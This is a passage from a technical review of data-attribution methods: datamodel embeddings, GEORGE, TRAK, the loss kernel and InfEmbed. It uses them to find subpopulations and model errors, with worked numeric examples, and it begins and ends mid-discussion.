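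The second component, $v_2$, is the direction at right angles to $v_1$ along which the embeddings spread the most, and so on. The first $k$ components are also the $k$ directions from which we can rebuild the embeddings with the smallest squared error.

A component has one coordinate per training image, so it is a weighting of the training set. A target's score is its projection $v^\top \hat\theta$ onto the component $v$. The score is high if the target has positive weights on the training images with positive coordinates and negative weights on those with negative coordinates. Ranking the targets by score puts one group at the top and another at the bottom.

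Ilyas and colleagues computed the components from the embeddings of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using datamodels with a subsampling fraction of 50%, and then scored the training and test images on each component. They analysed all ten classes together, so a component can link images with different labels, unlike their spectral clusters. Because every image has a score on every component, a white horse with a rider can belong to one group for its colour and another for its rider.

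### The two ends of a component

Suppose the training set has two photographs of boats and two of planes, all against a blue background, and four test images have these embeddings of length one:

| Target | Boat photo 1 | Boat photo 2 | Plane photo 1 | Plane photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Boat B | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plane C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
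| Plane D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The first component is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and explains 82% of the variance. Both boats score 0.9 on it and both planes score −0.9. If we remove the two boat photographs from the training set, the predicted margin falls by 0.8 for each boat and rises by 1.0 for each plane. These photographs help the network classify the boats but hurt it on the planes, because they teach it that a blue background means a boat.

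The second component is (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), which puts boat A at one end and boat B at the other. Removing boat photo 1 lowers boat A's predicted margin by 0.7 and boat B's by 0.1, so there is no trade-off between them. The ranking alone does not show whether a component represents a trade-off or effects in the same direction that differ in size.

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues show the images at the ends of the first three components and of the 76th, which they picked at random from the top 100. An appendix shows more examples, including some from the FMoW satellite photographs. The training and test images at one end of a component share the same visible feature, such as a pose and a combination of colours. Images at opposite ends either share the feature but have different labels, or have the same label but differ in the feature.

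Ilyas and colleagues suggest that both patterns are trade-offs. The first would work like the boats and planes above. An example of the second would be a weighting that favours dark cats and pale dogs. Those training images would help with dark cats in the test set but would also push pale cats towards the label "dog".

### Removing the training images behind a component

To check the trade-off, Ilyas and colleagues drew three components at random from the top 50. For each component, they removed the training images with either the most positive or the most negative coordinates and retrained 20 networks on the rest. They repeated this with different numbers of images removed. They measured the average change in margin for the 100 test images with the highest scores, the 100 with the lowest, and the whole test set of 10,000.

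| Removed training images | Highest-scoring 100 | Lowest-scoring 100 | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive coordinates | Margin falls | Margin rises | Negligible change |
| Most negative coordinates | Margin rises | Margin falls | Negligible change |

The effects grew with the number of images removed. Ilyas and colleagues also compared the measured changes with the datamodels' predictions and call the predictions accurate, but report no correlation in the text. In the body of the paper they describe the result as a change in accuracy, but they measured margins, and a high margin can fall a long way before the network makes a mistake.

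The rise in margin is the most informative result. Removing training data usually makes a classifier worse, so an improvement at the opposite end is hard to explain unless the removed images were hurting those predictions. For these three components, the evidence for the trade-off therefore goes beyond visual inspection of the images.

The datamodels also predict the directions in the table. If a target's embedding points roughly the same way as a component, the target's weights on the images with the component's largest coordinates add up to a large positive number, so its predicted margin falls when those images are removed. Earlier experiments had already shown that datamodels predict the effects of targeted removals well, so a failure would have been surprising. These results show that the predictions also hold for training images chosen through a component that summarises thousands of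 embeddings, and for test images that weren't used to compute it.

Ilyas and colleagues read the negligible effect on the whole test set as a sign that different components affect the networks roughly separately, just as the components are at right angles. An average close to zero is weak evidence for this, because gains and losses can cancel. In the example with boats and planes, removing both boat photographs changes every margin by at least 0.8, yet the average over the four targets changes by only 0.1. A more convincing test would be to remove the images behind one component and measure the effect on the test images at the two ends of another.

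The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether the visible feature is the one that matters. If the high end of a component consists mostly of birds in a certain pose, the training images with the largest coordinates are probably birds too, and removing many birds of any kind would lower the margins for birds in general. The natural control would be to remove the same number of random birds, or to measure the other birds in the test set, but Ilyas and colleagues report neither for the components. The retraining shows that the networks rely on these training images for this group, but a person still has to guess which shared feature of the images matters.

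None of this verifies the spectral clusters, although the same method would work for them. One could add up the embeddings in a cluster, remove the training images with the largest totals, and compare the change in margin inside the cluster with the change for the rest of the class.

### Are datamodel embeddings richer than a network's own representations?

Ilyas and colleagues also ran PCA on penultimate-layer representations and compared the effective dimension of these representations and datamodel embeddings, meaning the number of components needed to explain a given share of the variance. For the representations of a network trained on CIFAR-10, ten components were enough to explain 90% of the variance according to the main text, or 95% according to an appendix caption. For datamodel embeddings, 500 components explained only 50%.

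Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the space of datamodel embeddings seems significantly richer than that of the representations. They support this with pictures. Beyond the tenth component, the groups from the representations looked less coherent and differed between training and test images. The 76th component of the datamodel embeddings still showed a clear group in both.

Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The network's penultimate layer has 512 units, so its representations need at most 512 components, while the datamodel embeddings have 50,000 coordinates. Ten is also the number of classes. Training pushes the network to separate the classes, so most of the variance probably lies between them, and any subpopulations within a class would have to show up in the small remainder. Running PCA on one class at a time would have been a fairer baseline.

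Noise in the weights is the other reason to doubt that a high effective dimension means the networks rely on many features. For a target from the training set, the regression can use only about half of the 300,000 networks, or about three for each of the 50,000 weights. The L1 penalty does not guarantee that every nonzero weight reflects a real effect, and Ilyas and colleagues leave confidence intervals for the weights to future work. Errors scattered over thousands of coordinates would raise the effective dimension even if the networks relied on only a few features.

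A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 real directions carry 48% of the variance, and the other 52% is independent noise spread evenly over all the coordinates. With 50,000 embeddings of 50,000 coordinates each, the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices implies that the next 400 components capture about 3% of the noise, or 1.6% of the total variance. The first 500 components would then carry just under 50% of the variance, almost exactly the reported figure, even though 400 of them would reflect only noise.

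Real dependence can also raise the dimension without revealing any groups. The model's prediction for a photograph may depend heavily on two near-duplicates in the training set that don't affect any other target. The photograph's weights would be correct and would add a new direction, but that direction would not describe a subpopulation.

The noise is probably not independent either, because all targets share one pool of networks. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network with an unusually high output on one picture of a dog is likely to have one on others. The errors in the weights of different dog pictures are therefore correlated. In principle, this could produce a component on which dogs score highly even though its training coordinates are accidental. The images at its ends would still look alike, so coherent pictures are not enough to rule out noise. The training and test images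 would probably still agree too, because both sets of datamodels draw on the same networks.

Removing training images would expose such a component, because the margins would hardly move. The margins did move as predicted for the three components that Ilyas and colleagues tested, so at least some of the top 50 are real. This is weak evidence about the next 450. None of their experiments shows whether the 500-component figure comes from richness or estimation noise.

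One possible test is to fit the datamodels separately on each half of the pool of networks. Independent errors would differ between the halves, so any variance the two sets of embeddings share would have to come from real dependence. Another is to check whether the effective dimension falls as the number of networks grows.

The question matters because, if the datamodels are exact, the variance along a component $v$ measures how much the networks' outputs change when we reweight the training set along $v$. The sum of the squared projections of the unscaled embeddings on $v$ then equals the total squared change in the outputs. Shah and colleagues build on this link when they apply PCA to residual datamodels to compare two learning algorithms. Noise in the datamodel weights weakens the link, since some of the variance then corresponds to no change in the outputs.

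Two other experiments compare the embeddings without relying on variance. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues looked for small sets of training images whose removal makes the networks misclassify a given CIFAR-10 test image. For 20% of the test images, removing 40 training images chosen using datamodel weights was enough. They also tried four other ways of choosing images, including distance between representations, and the best of these needed more than 600 removals for the same result. Averaging the representation rankings from up to 1,000 networks did not noticeably change the effect of the removals.

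The second experiment used the geographic coordinates attached to the FMoW photographs. Ilyas and colleagues took test images photographed within a given distance of some training image and checked whether that training image was among the ten with the largest datamodel weights. Datamodels consistently found these nearby photographs more often than distance between representations did. Location is a standard that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the pictures.

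Together, these two results are stronger evidence for datamodel embeddings than the effective dimension is. But they concern single targets and their closest training images, and do not compare the subpopulations that each embedding yields.

### Finding hidden subclasses in a network's own representations

Penultimate-layer representations can also reveal subpopulations, at a far lower cost. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), introduced GEORGE, a method for finding and correcting subclasses that the labels leave out and on which a classifier does badly. It has three steps:

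1. Train a network on the ordinary class labels.
2. Within each class, cluster the penultimate-layer representations. GEORGE usually compresses them first with UMAP, a method that maps vectors to a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close together.
3. Train a second network that minimises the average loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

GEORGE tries between two and ten clusters per class and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then tries splitting each cluster into five, because Sohoni and colleagues found that standard methods often missed small groups.

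They tested GEORGE on four datasets with known subclasses, so they could score the clusters. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. In the digits dataset, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, and 95% of the eights are removed. CelebA has celebrity photographs labelled "blond" or "not blond". The fourth dataset has images of benign and malignant skin lesions, and about half of the benign images include a brightly coloured patch.

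The following table shows each difficult subclass's share of its class and the cluster that best matches the subclass. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. GEORGE reached at least these values in every trial.

| Subclass | Share of class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
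| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The eights and the lesions without a patch form fairly clean clusters. The other three clusters contain most of the subclass, but 70% to 87% of their members come from outside it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE reduced each image's representation to a single number, its position relative to the boundary between the classes. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially picks out the images that the first network got wrong or nearly got wrong, so those clusters group images by error more than by a shared feature.

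GEORGE also found groups that the known labels did not describe. In 60% of the trials on lesions, it split those without a patch into two clusters. In one cluster, 77% of the lesions had required a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in the other. In 60% of the trials on digits, it split the sevens by style. Sohoni and colleagues describe a small cluster of sevens with a bar through the stem, on which the network's accuracy was below 90%.

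The third step works as an intervention on the groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 63.3% to 76.2%, compared with 90.7% when the same method used the true subclass labels. On the digits, it rose from 93.9% to 95.7%, close to the 96.8% with true labels. As a control, Sohoni and colleagues trained networks on random groups with the same sizes as the true subclasses, and these generally performed about as well as networks trained the standard way.

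CelebA is an exception. Accuracy on its worst subclass rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, but Sohoni and colleagues write that GEORGE did poorly on this dataset even compared with the control methods, which included the random groups. So the improvement is not evidence that the clusters were meaningful.

Clustering embeddings from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images, solved the problem. Accuracy on the worst CelebA subclass reached 86.0%, about the same as the 85.9% achieved with true labels. But the BiT embeddings gave worse results on the other three datasets and never isolated the eights. GEORGE would not have chosen them for CelebA by itself either, because their silhouette score was lower than that of the original network's representations. Architecture also matters, since the digit subclasses separated well in a simple convolutional network but much less in one with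 only fully connected layers.

### What each kind of similarity can reveal

Sohoni and colleagues give a good argument for using a network's own representations to find subclasses. Because the network's prediction is a fixed function of the representation, the network must be equally accurate on two subclasses of a class if their representations have exactly the same distribution. The larger the difference in accuracy, the more separable the subclasses must be. Representations are therefore well suited to finding subclasses on which a particular network does worse than on the rest of the class, if the clustering algorithm detects the separation.

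The argument applies only to the network as currently trained. Suppose a network is equally accurate on horses seen from the front and from the side, and its representations mix the two views completely. Its predictions on the front views might still depend on 40 training photographs, and those on the side views on 400 others. Removing the 40 would then reduce accuracy only on the front views, but the current representations would not reveal this. Datamodel embeddings can separate the two groups because their weights describe how predictions change when the training set changes, at least for groups whose size suits the subsampling fraction. They also identify the training images that each group depends on, which someone would need to know to correct the data.

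Conversely, two images may depend on the same training data and still occupy different places in one network's representation, because of the random seed or because one lies closer to the class boundary. Someone who wants to know where a network already in use makes mistakes would therefore learn more from its representations than from datamodel embeddings. GEORGE needs only that network, the clustering and one further training run, so it takes roughly two to three times as long as ordinary training, while the datamodels behind the CIFAR-10 components required training 300,000 networks.

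## Can the embeddings be computed without training thousands of models?

The CIFAR-10 components came from 300,000 small networks. Using heavily optimised code, Ilyas and colleagues trained each one in 17 seconds on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Training all of them therefore took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or seven and a half days on a machine with eight A100s.

They trained a separate pool for each subsampling fraction. In the table below, only the GPU-hours for 50% are based on a reported training time. The other estimates are based on the assumption that training time is proportional to subset size.

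| Subsampling fraction | CIFAR-10 networks | FMoW networks | Estimated GPU-hours, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | none | 1,400 |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 | 1,400 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 | 4,250 |

By this estimate, the four CIFAR-10 pools took about 8,500 GPU-hours. The 1.5 million networks trained on 10% of the images took no more compute than the 300,000 trained on 50%, because each used a fifth as many images.

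The regressions also take compute. Each of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images needs its own regression, with 50,000 unknown weights. When each model is trained on 50% of the training set, the indicator vectors form a matrix with 15 billion entries. Standard solvers needed too much memory or were too slow, so Ilyas and colleagues wrote their own. With a fast solver, training the models takes most of the compute, and Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) treat the regression as negligible by comparison in *TRAK*.

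Larger datasets require much more computation. Park and colleagues also fitted datamodels to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 30,000 networks and put the computing time at 525,000 minutes on one A100 GPU, or about a year. That is one network for every 43 training images, whereas the CIFAR-10 pool had six networks for every training image. Matching the CIFAR-10 ratio would take about 260 GPU-years, although a sparse regression may not need that many networks.

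Fitting the datamodels to smaller networks saves compute, but is useful only if small and large networks depend on the same training data. Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, keeps the original architecture and replaces most of the retraining with a calculation on gradients.

### How TRAK estimates the weights

TRAK stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. It starts from logistic regression, a classifier whose log-odds are a linear function of its inputs. For such a classifier, a formula from 1981 estimates how the output on a target would change if one training example were missing, with no retraining. Park and colleagues approximate a deep network by a logistic regression and then apply a simplified version of the formula:

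1. Train a network and linearise its output. The output is the log-odds of the correct class, $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class. Near the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the output on a target $x$ is approximately $f(x;\hat\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)$. This is a logistic regression whose input is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ instead of the image.
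2. Shorten the gradients. Each has one entry per network parameter, often millions. Multiplying by a random matrix $P$ reduces it to $k$ numbers, $\phi(x) = P^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta)$, and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Park and colleagues use $k = 20{,}000$ for CIFAR-10.
3. Compute a score for every training example at once:

$$\tau(x) = \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top Q$$

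The rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training examples. $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is their Gram matrix, which records how often gradients point in each direction. $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with the entry $1 - p_j$ for training example $j$. The method repeats the computation with several networks, each trained on a different random subset. It averages $Q$ over the networks, averages the rest of the formula separately, and multiplies the two averages. Finally, it moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest scores to zero, as the L1 penalty does for datamodels. This last step helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes.

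The result has one coordinate per training example, so it can fill a row of the datamodel matrix.

For example, suppose $k = 2$ and the target is a boat photograph with projected gradient (1, −0.5). The training set has two copies of another boat photograph and one seaplane photograph. The Gram matrix then has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Training image | Projected gradient | Dot product with target | After inverse Gram matrix | Correct-class probability | Score |
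|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Copy of boat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Seaplane | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.15 |

The dot products alone would give each copy of a duplicated training image full credit. The inverse Gram matrix divides the credit between the copies, because either one alone would have most of the effect of both. The factor $1 - p$ lowers the scores of training images that the network already classifies confidently, since their loss has little further effect on the parameters.

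Duplicates are also one reason to train each network on its own random subset. TRAK splits the credit equally between two copies if both are in the subset, but gives one copy all of it if the other is absent. Averaging over subsets therefore brings TRAK's scores closer to datamodel weights, which are also average influences over subsets.

Even so, the two methods may differ for large groups. By the formula in step 3, ten copies of an image would each get a tenth of the credit in a network trained on all ten. In a datamodel at 50%, each of ten interchangeable images gets only 0.2% of the group's effect. TRAK scores might therefore retain common features that such a datamodel misses. But the scores could still be small, because $1 - p$ is close to zero when the network classifies the whole group with confidence. Park and colleagues don't test how group size affects the scores.

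### Accuracy and cost

Park and colleagues define the linear datamodeling score to compare attribution methods. They draw 100 random halves of the training set, train five networks on each, and average the five outputs on every target. They then sum each target's attribution scores over the training examples in each half. The rank correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs across the 100 halves measures how well the method predicts that target, and the final score is the mean correlation over 2,000 targets.

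The following table shows the results on four tasks. CIFAR-2 contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. In QNLI, a fine-tuned BERT model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | TRAK networks | TRAK GPU-minutes | TRAK score | Datamodel networks | Datamodel GPU-minutes | Datamodel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
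| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK scored higher than datamodels on every task and used between 125 and 275 times less computation. The comparison somewhat favors TRAK, because 5,000 networks are very few for estimating a datamodel's 50,000 weights. The CIFAR-10 components came from a pool 60 times larger. Park and colleagues acknowledge that datamodels can outperform TRAK when given more computation.

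The scores are also modest in absolute terms. A rank correlation of 0.271 leaves most of the variation unexplained, although part of that variation is randomness between training runs that no method could predict. With 100 networks and slightly different settings, TRAK reached 0.413 on CIFAR-10.

Older gradient methods did far worse. Influence functions, again with gradients from the last layer only, scored 0.037 on CIFAR-10. TracIn, which adds up dot products between gradients from several points in training, scored 0.056. The inverse Gram matrix seems to account for most of TRAK's advantage over TracIn. When Park and colleagues removed it on CIFAR-2, the score fell from 0.499 to 0.056, while removing the factor $1 - p$ lowered it only to 0.391.

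They also replaced the full gradients with penultimate-layer representations, which is equivalent to using only last-layer gradients. The CIFAR-10 score dropped from 0.413 to 0.120. This supports the earlier suspicion that influence functions did poorly on deep networks at least partly because of the last-layer shortcut. It also suggests that penultimate-layer representations leave out much of what determines how a prediction depends on the training data.

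TRAK can work with fewer than 20 full training runs. Park and colleagues saved parameters at several points in each run and treated every saved version as a separate network. With 100 versions from five runs, the CIFAR-10 score was 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. In another test, stopping each run after 15 passes through the data instead of 25 lowered the score from 0.308 to 0.293. Stopping after five passes was too early and lowered it to 0.204.

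### Do TRAK scores give the same embedding?

Two methods can predict outputs about equally well and still produce different vectors. Park and colleagues compared TRAK scores with datamodel weights for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using only training images with a nonzero datamodel weight. The average rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks and 0.19 with 20. For influence functions and TracIn, it was 0.03 or less.

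A correlation of 0.26 is low for a replacement for datamodel weights, but it may understate how similar the embeddings are for clustering. Rank correlation counts tiny weights as much as large ones, whereas the cosine between two embeddings depends mostly on the large ones. Noise in the datamodel weights also lowers the correlation. If both sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the true weights and independent errors, their correlation with each other would be only 0.25.

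For subpopulations, it would be more useful to know whether two targets that are close under one method are also close under the other. Park and colleagues don't report this, and they don't run spectral clustering on TRAK scores. We can, however, work out what such a clustering would measure. Take a single network, skip the thresholding, and suppose that every training example has the same value $q$ of $1 - p_j$. The dot product of two TRAK embeddings is then

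$$\tau(x)^\top \tau(x') = q^2\, \phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} \phi(x')$$

Two targets therefore have similar embeddings when their gradients are similar after the correction for common directions. Clustering the TRAK embeddings from one network amounts to clustering these corrected gradients, even though each embedding has a coordinate for every training example.

The formula also limits the effective dimension, because the embeddings from a single network span at most $k$ dimensions before thresholding, whatever the size of the training set. Averaging over networks raises this limit. The effective dimension found by a PCA of TRAK embeddings could therefore depend on $k$ as well as on the variety of features the networks rely on, which would make it even harder to interpret than it is for datamodels.

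Park and colleagues tested TRAK scores in two applications that originally used datamodels. They first repeated the search for small sets of CIFAR-10 training images whose removal causes an error on a target image. With scores from 100 networks, they found such sets about as well as with datamodels from 50,000 networks. This is good evidence that the largest scores for each target are reliable, since those scores determine which images to remove, but it does not test the similarity between targets.

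The second application is Shah and colleagues' comparison of learning algorithms. Their method removes the part of one algorithm's datamodels that is shared with the other's, then applies PCA to the remainder. They compared networks trained with and without augmentation on Living17, a set of ImageNet animal photographs in 17 classes. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison using TRAK scores from 100 networks and again found a group of images with spider webs, with about a hundredth of the original computation.

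That is the closest published test of using TRAK to find subpopulations. Shah and colleagues had already tested spider webs by adding them to other images, so there is good reason to think the networks rely on them. But Park and colleagues knew which feature to expect. They describe the features they found as similar to the original ones and do not report how much the two groups of images overlap.

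### From image classifiers to language models

TRAK needs only a suitable output and its gradient, so it also applies to models that do not classify images. Park and colleagues used it on CLIP models, which are trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The target is then an image–caption pair, and each coordinate of its TRAK vector corresponds to one such pair in the training set.

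For each of 100 targets, they removed the 400 training pairs with the highest scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. The similarity between the target's image and caption embeddings fell by 0.36 on average, on a scale adjusted for the usual range of similarities. Removing the 400 nearest pairs in the model's own embedding space lowered it by only 0.11. In this case too, distance between a model's representations poorly predicted which training data its output depended on.

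They also applied TRAK to mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 1.56 million short encyclopedia abstracts and picked 50 facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning. Each coordinate corresponds to one abstract, so the vectors describe how the model depends on the fine-tuning data but not on the much larger pretraining corpus.

The standard benchmark for this task checks whether an attribution method gives high ranks to abstracts that express the fact. The benchmark measures this by the reciprocal of the rank of the first such abstract, averaged over facts. TRAK scored 0.42, well below the 0.77 of BM25, a search method that compares words and ignores the model. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned new models without the abstracts that each approach picked out:

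| Abstracts removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 17,914 | 34% |
| Highest BM25 scores | 18,146 | 10% |
| All those labelled as expressing the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

Removing every abstract labelled with a fact usually did not stop the model from stating that fact. Park and colleagues suggest that the labels may contain errors, that the model may combine several facts, or that it may learn from sentence structure. For example, an abstract about a Bulgarian could help the model complete a sentence about a Korean.

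This result is a reason not to assume, when looking for subpopulations in text, that a model depends on passages about the same subject as a unit. The removals confirm that TRAK identifies useful abstracts for these facts as a set, but they do not show that clusters of TRAK vectors would be meaningful, because Park and colleagues do not group the facts by their scores.

### Grouping examples by their response to small changes in the network

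Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, need only one trained network. They make many small random changes to its parameters and record how the loss on each example changes. Two examples are similar if their losses tend to rise and fall together. The method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ and define a probability distribution over nearby parameters:

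$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\beta L_n(\theta)\right)\, \mathcal{N}\left(\theta \mid \hat\theta, \gamma^{-1} I\right)$$

The first factor gives more weight to parameters with a low total training loss $L_n$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The second is a bell-shaped distribution around $\hat\theta$ that narrows as $\gamma$ grows.
2. Draw samples from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to steps like those of ordinary training.
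3. Record the loss $\ell$ on every example for each sampled set of parameters.
4. Compute the loss kernel, which is the covariance of the losses for every pair of examples, $K(x, x') = \mathrm{Cov}\left[\ell(x;\theta), \ell(x';\theta)\right]$. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation between −1 and 1.

Suppose four altered networks have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 on one boat photograph, and 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 on another. The two sets of losses have a correlation of 1. A frog photograph with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0 with both. In effect, each photograph has a vector with one coordinate per altered network instead of one per training example.

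The kernel is still closely related to attribution. If a training example $z$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$ in the total loss, then in the distribution above the expected loss on a target $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{Cov}\left[\ell(z;\theta), \ell(x;\theta)\right]$$

A positive covariance means that more weight on $z$ would lower the loss on $x$. Adam and colleagues compare pairs of examples from a single collection to find related ones. If the rows were instead targets and the columns training examples, the covariances would form an attribution matrix with the same coordinates as the datamodel matrix.

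They first tried the kernel on a small transformer trained to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97. If the two tasks depend on separate parameters and the loss is the sum of a separate term for each task, random changes to the two sets of parameters are independent. The covariance between the tasks should then be zero. Over 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division clustered tightly around zero, while those within each task were much larger. A two-dimensional UMAP map showed one cluster for each task and a small third one for divisions of zero.

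Unlike the CIFAR-10 clusters, this test has a known correct answer, but it is easy because the two tasks used separate input symbols. Some of the parameters were therefore separate by design, and the symbols alone would have been enough to tell the tasks apart. Adam and colleagues note that they don't understand the network well enough to confirm that it handles the two tasks independently.

Their larger experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier, and 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images. Computing the kernel took three hours on four A100s (12 GPU-hours), less than a hundredth of the compute used for the CIFAR-10 pool at 50%. On the map, animals were largely separate from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds and insects formed their own regions. The correlation table had a block structure similar to that of WordNet, a database of English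 words from which ImageNet takes its class hierarchy.

The untrained network showed no such structure, so the groups do not come from the pictures alone. The broad groups appeared early in training and the finer ones later. However, most of this structure is coarser than the class labels, whereas subpopulations are usually finer. The evidence for finer patterns again comes from looking at pictures. Adam and colleagues show the images most highly correlated with a given photograph, and these often share a colour, texture, shape or layout.

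Adam and colleagues did not remove training data or disable part of the network to check whether a group responds as a unit. They write that the kernel shows correlation, not causation, and present it as a way to generate hypotheses. The results also depend on the settings, especially $\gamma$. Because the kernel describes one trained network, it is useful for studying a network already in use, but a group it finds may not reappear after retraining with another random seed. They suggest extending the method to language models by using the loss on each token (a short piece of text), but leave this to future work.

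## Can attribution vectors expose a model's errors and spurious features?

The analyses so far look for groups of examples that depend on the same training data, whether or not the model classifies them correctly. Repairing a model also requires knowing which groups it fails on and which training examples are responsible. Two methods use attribution scores for this. InfEmbed clusters test examples by their influence scores to find groups with many errors. D3M starts from a group on which the model does badly and removes the training examples that hurt performance on that group.

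### Slices and coherence

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduced InfEmbed, a method for slice discovery. Slice discovery divides a labelled test set into groups, called slices, to reveal any group on which the model has low accuracy.

A slice can easily have low accuracy without explaining a model's errors. For example, a slice made up of all the misclassified examples has 0% accuracy but explains nothing. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports a similar problem with Domino, an earlier method that fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to CLIP embeddings, labels and predictions. Domino's top slice contained 64% of the model's false negatives, which is too broad a group to suggest how to fix the model.

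Wang and colleagues therefore also require coherence, meaning that the errors in a slice should have the same cause. For example, a fracture detector used at a new hospital might fail on some x-rays because of a scanner's signature and on others because the patients are different, and these two groups of errors belong in separate slices.

To make this measurable, they define the influence explanation of a test example $z$ as the vector of influence scores of all $N'$ training examples on it:

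$$E(z) = \left(I(z'_1, z), \dots, I(z'_{N'}, z)\right)$$

This is a row of the datamodel matrix, filled in with influence functions instead of regression weights. A slice is coherent if the influence explanations of its members are close together, so the ideal division into slices $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_K$ minimises

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j \in \Phi_k} \lVert E(z_i) - E(z_j)\rVert^2$$

The definition suits some causes better than others. If a model fails on children's x-rays because the training set has none, no training example caused the failure, and the influence scores can only show which other images the model used instead.

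### How InfEmbed shortens the vectors

An influence explanation has as many coordinates as there are training examples, which makes clustering expensive. InfEmbed replaces it with a much shorter vector. Wang and colleagues write influence without the minus sign in Koh and Liang's formula, so a positive score means that the training example helps, as with a datamodel weight:

$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

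The Hessian $H$ is too large to write down for a deep network, but it is feasible to multiply it by a vector. A procedure called the Arnoldi iteration does this repeatedly to find the directions in which the loss curves most. InfEmbed keeps $D$ of these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$, with their curvatures on the diagonal of a matrix $\lambda$, and approximates $H^{-1}$ by $M\lambda^{-1}M^\top$. The influence embedding of an example is then

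$$\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^\top \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The dot product of two influence embeddings, $\mu(z')^\top\mu(z)$, equals the approximate influence. Wang and colleagues use 500 Arnoldi steps and $D = 100$ by default, so each example has 100 coordinates, whatever the size of the training set. For larger networks they use gradients from only some of the layers.

Clustering the short vectors makes sense only if nearby influence embeddings imply similar influence explanations. For training example $n$, the difference between its influence on two test examples is $\mu(z'_n)^\top(\mu(z_i) - \mu(z_j))$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this dot product is at most the product of the squared lengths of the two vectors. Adding up over all training examples gives

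$$\lVert E(z_i) - E(z_j)\rVert^2 \le C\,\lVert \mu(z_i) - \mu(z_j)\rVert^2, \qquad C = \sum_{n=1}^{N'} \lVert \mu(z'_n)\rVert^2$$

Suppose there are two training images with influence embeddings (2, −1) and (1, 0), so that $C = 5 + 1 = 6$, and three test images:

| Test image | Influence embedding | Influence explanation | Squared distance from A, embeddings | Squared distance from A, explanations |
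|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1.2, 0.9) | (1.5, 1.2) | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| C | (1.1, 1.2) | (1.0, 1.1) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

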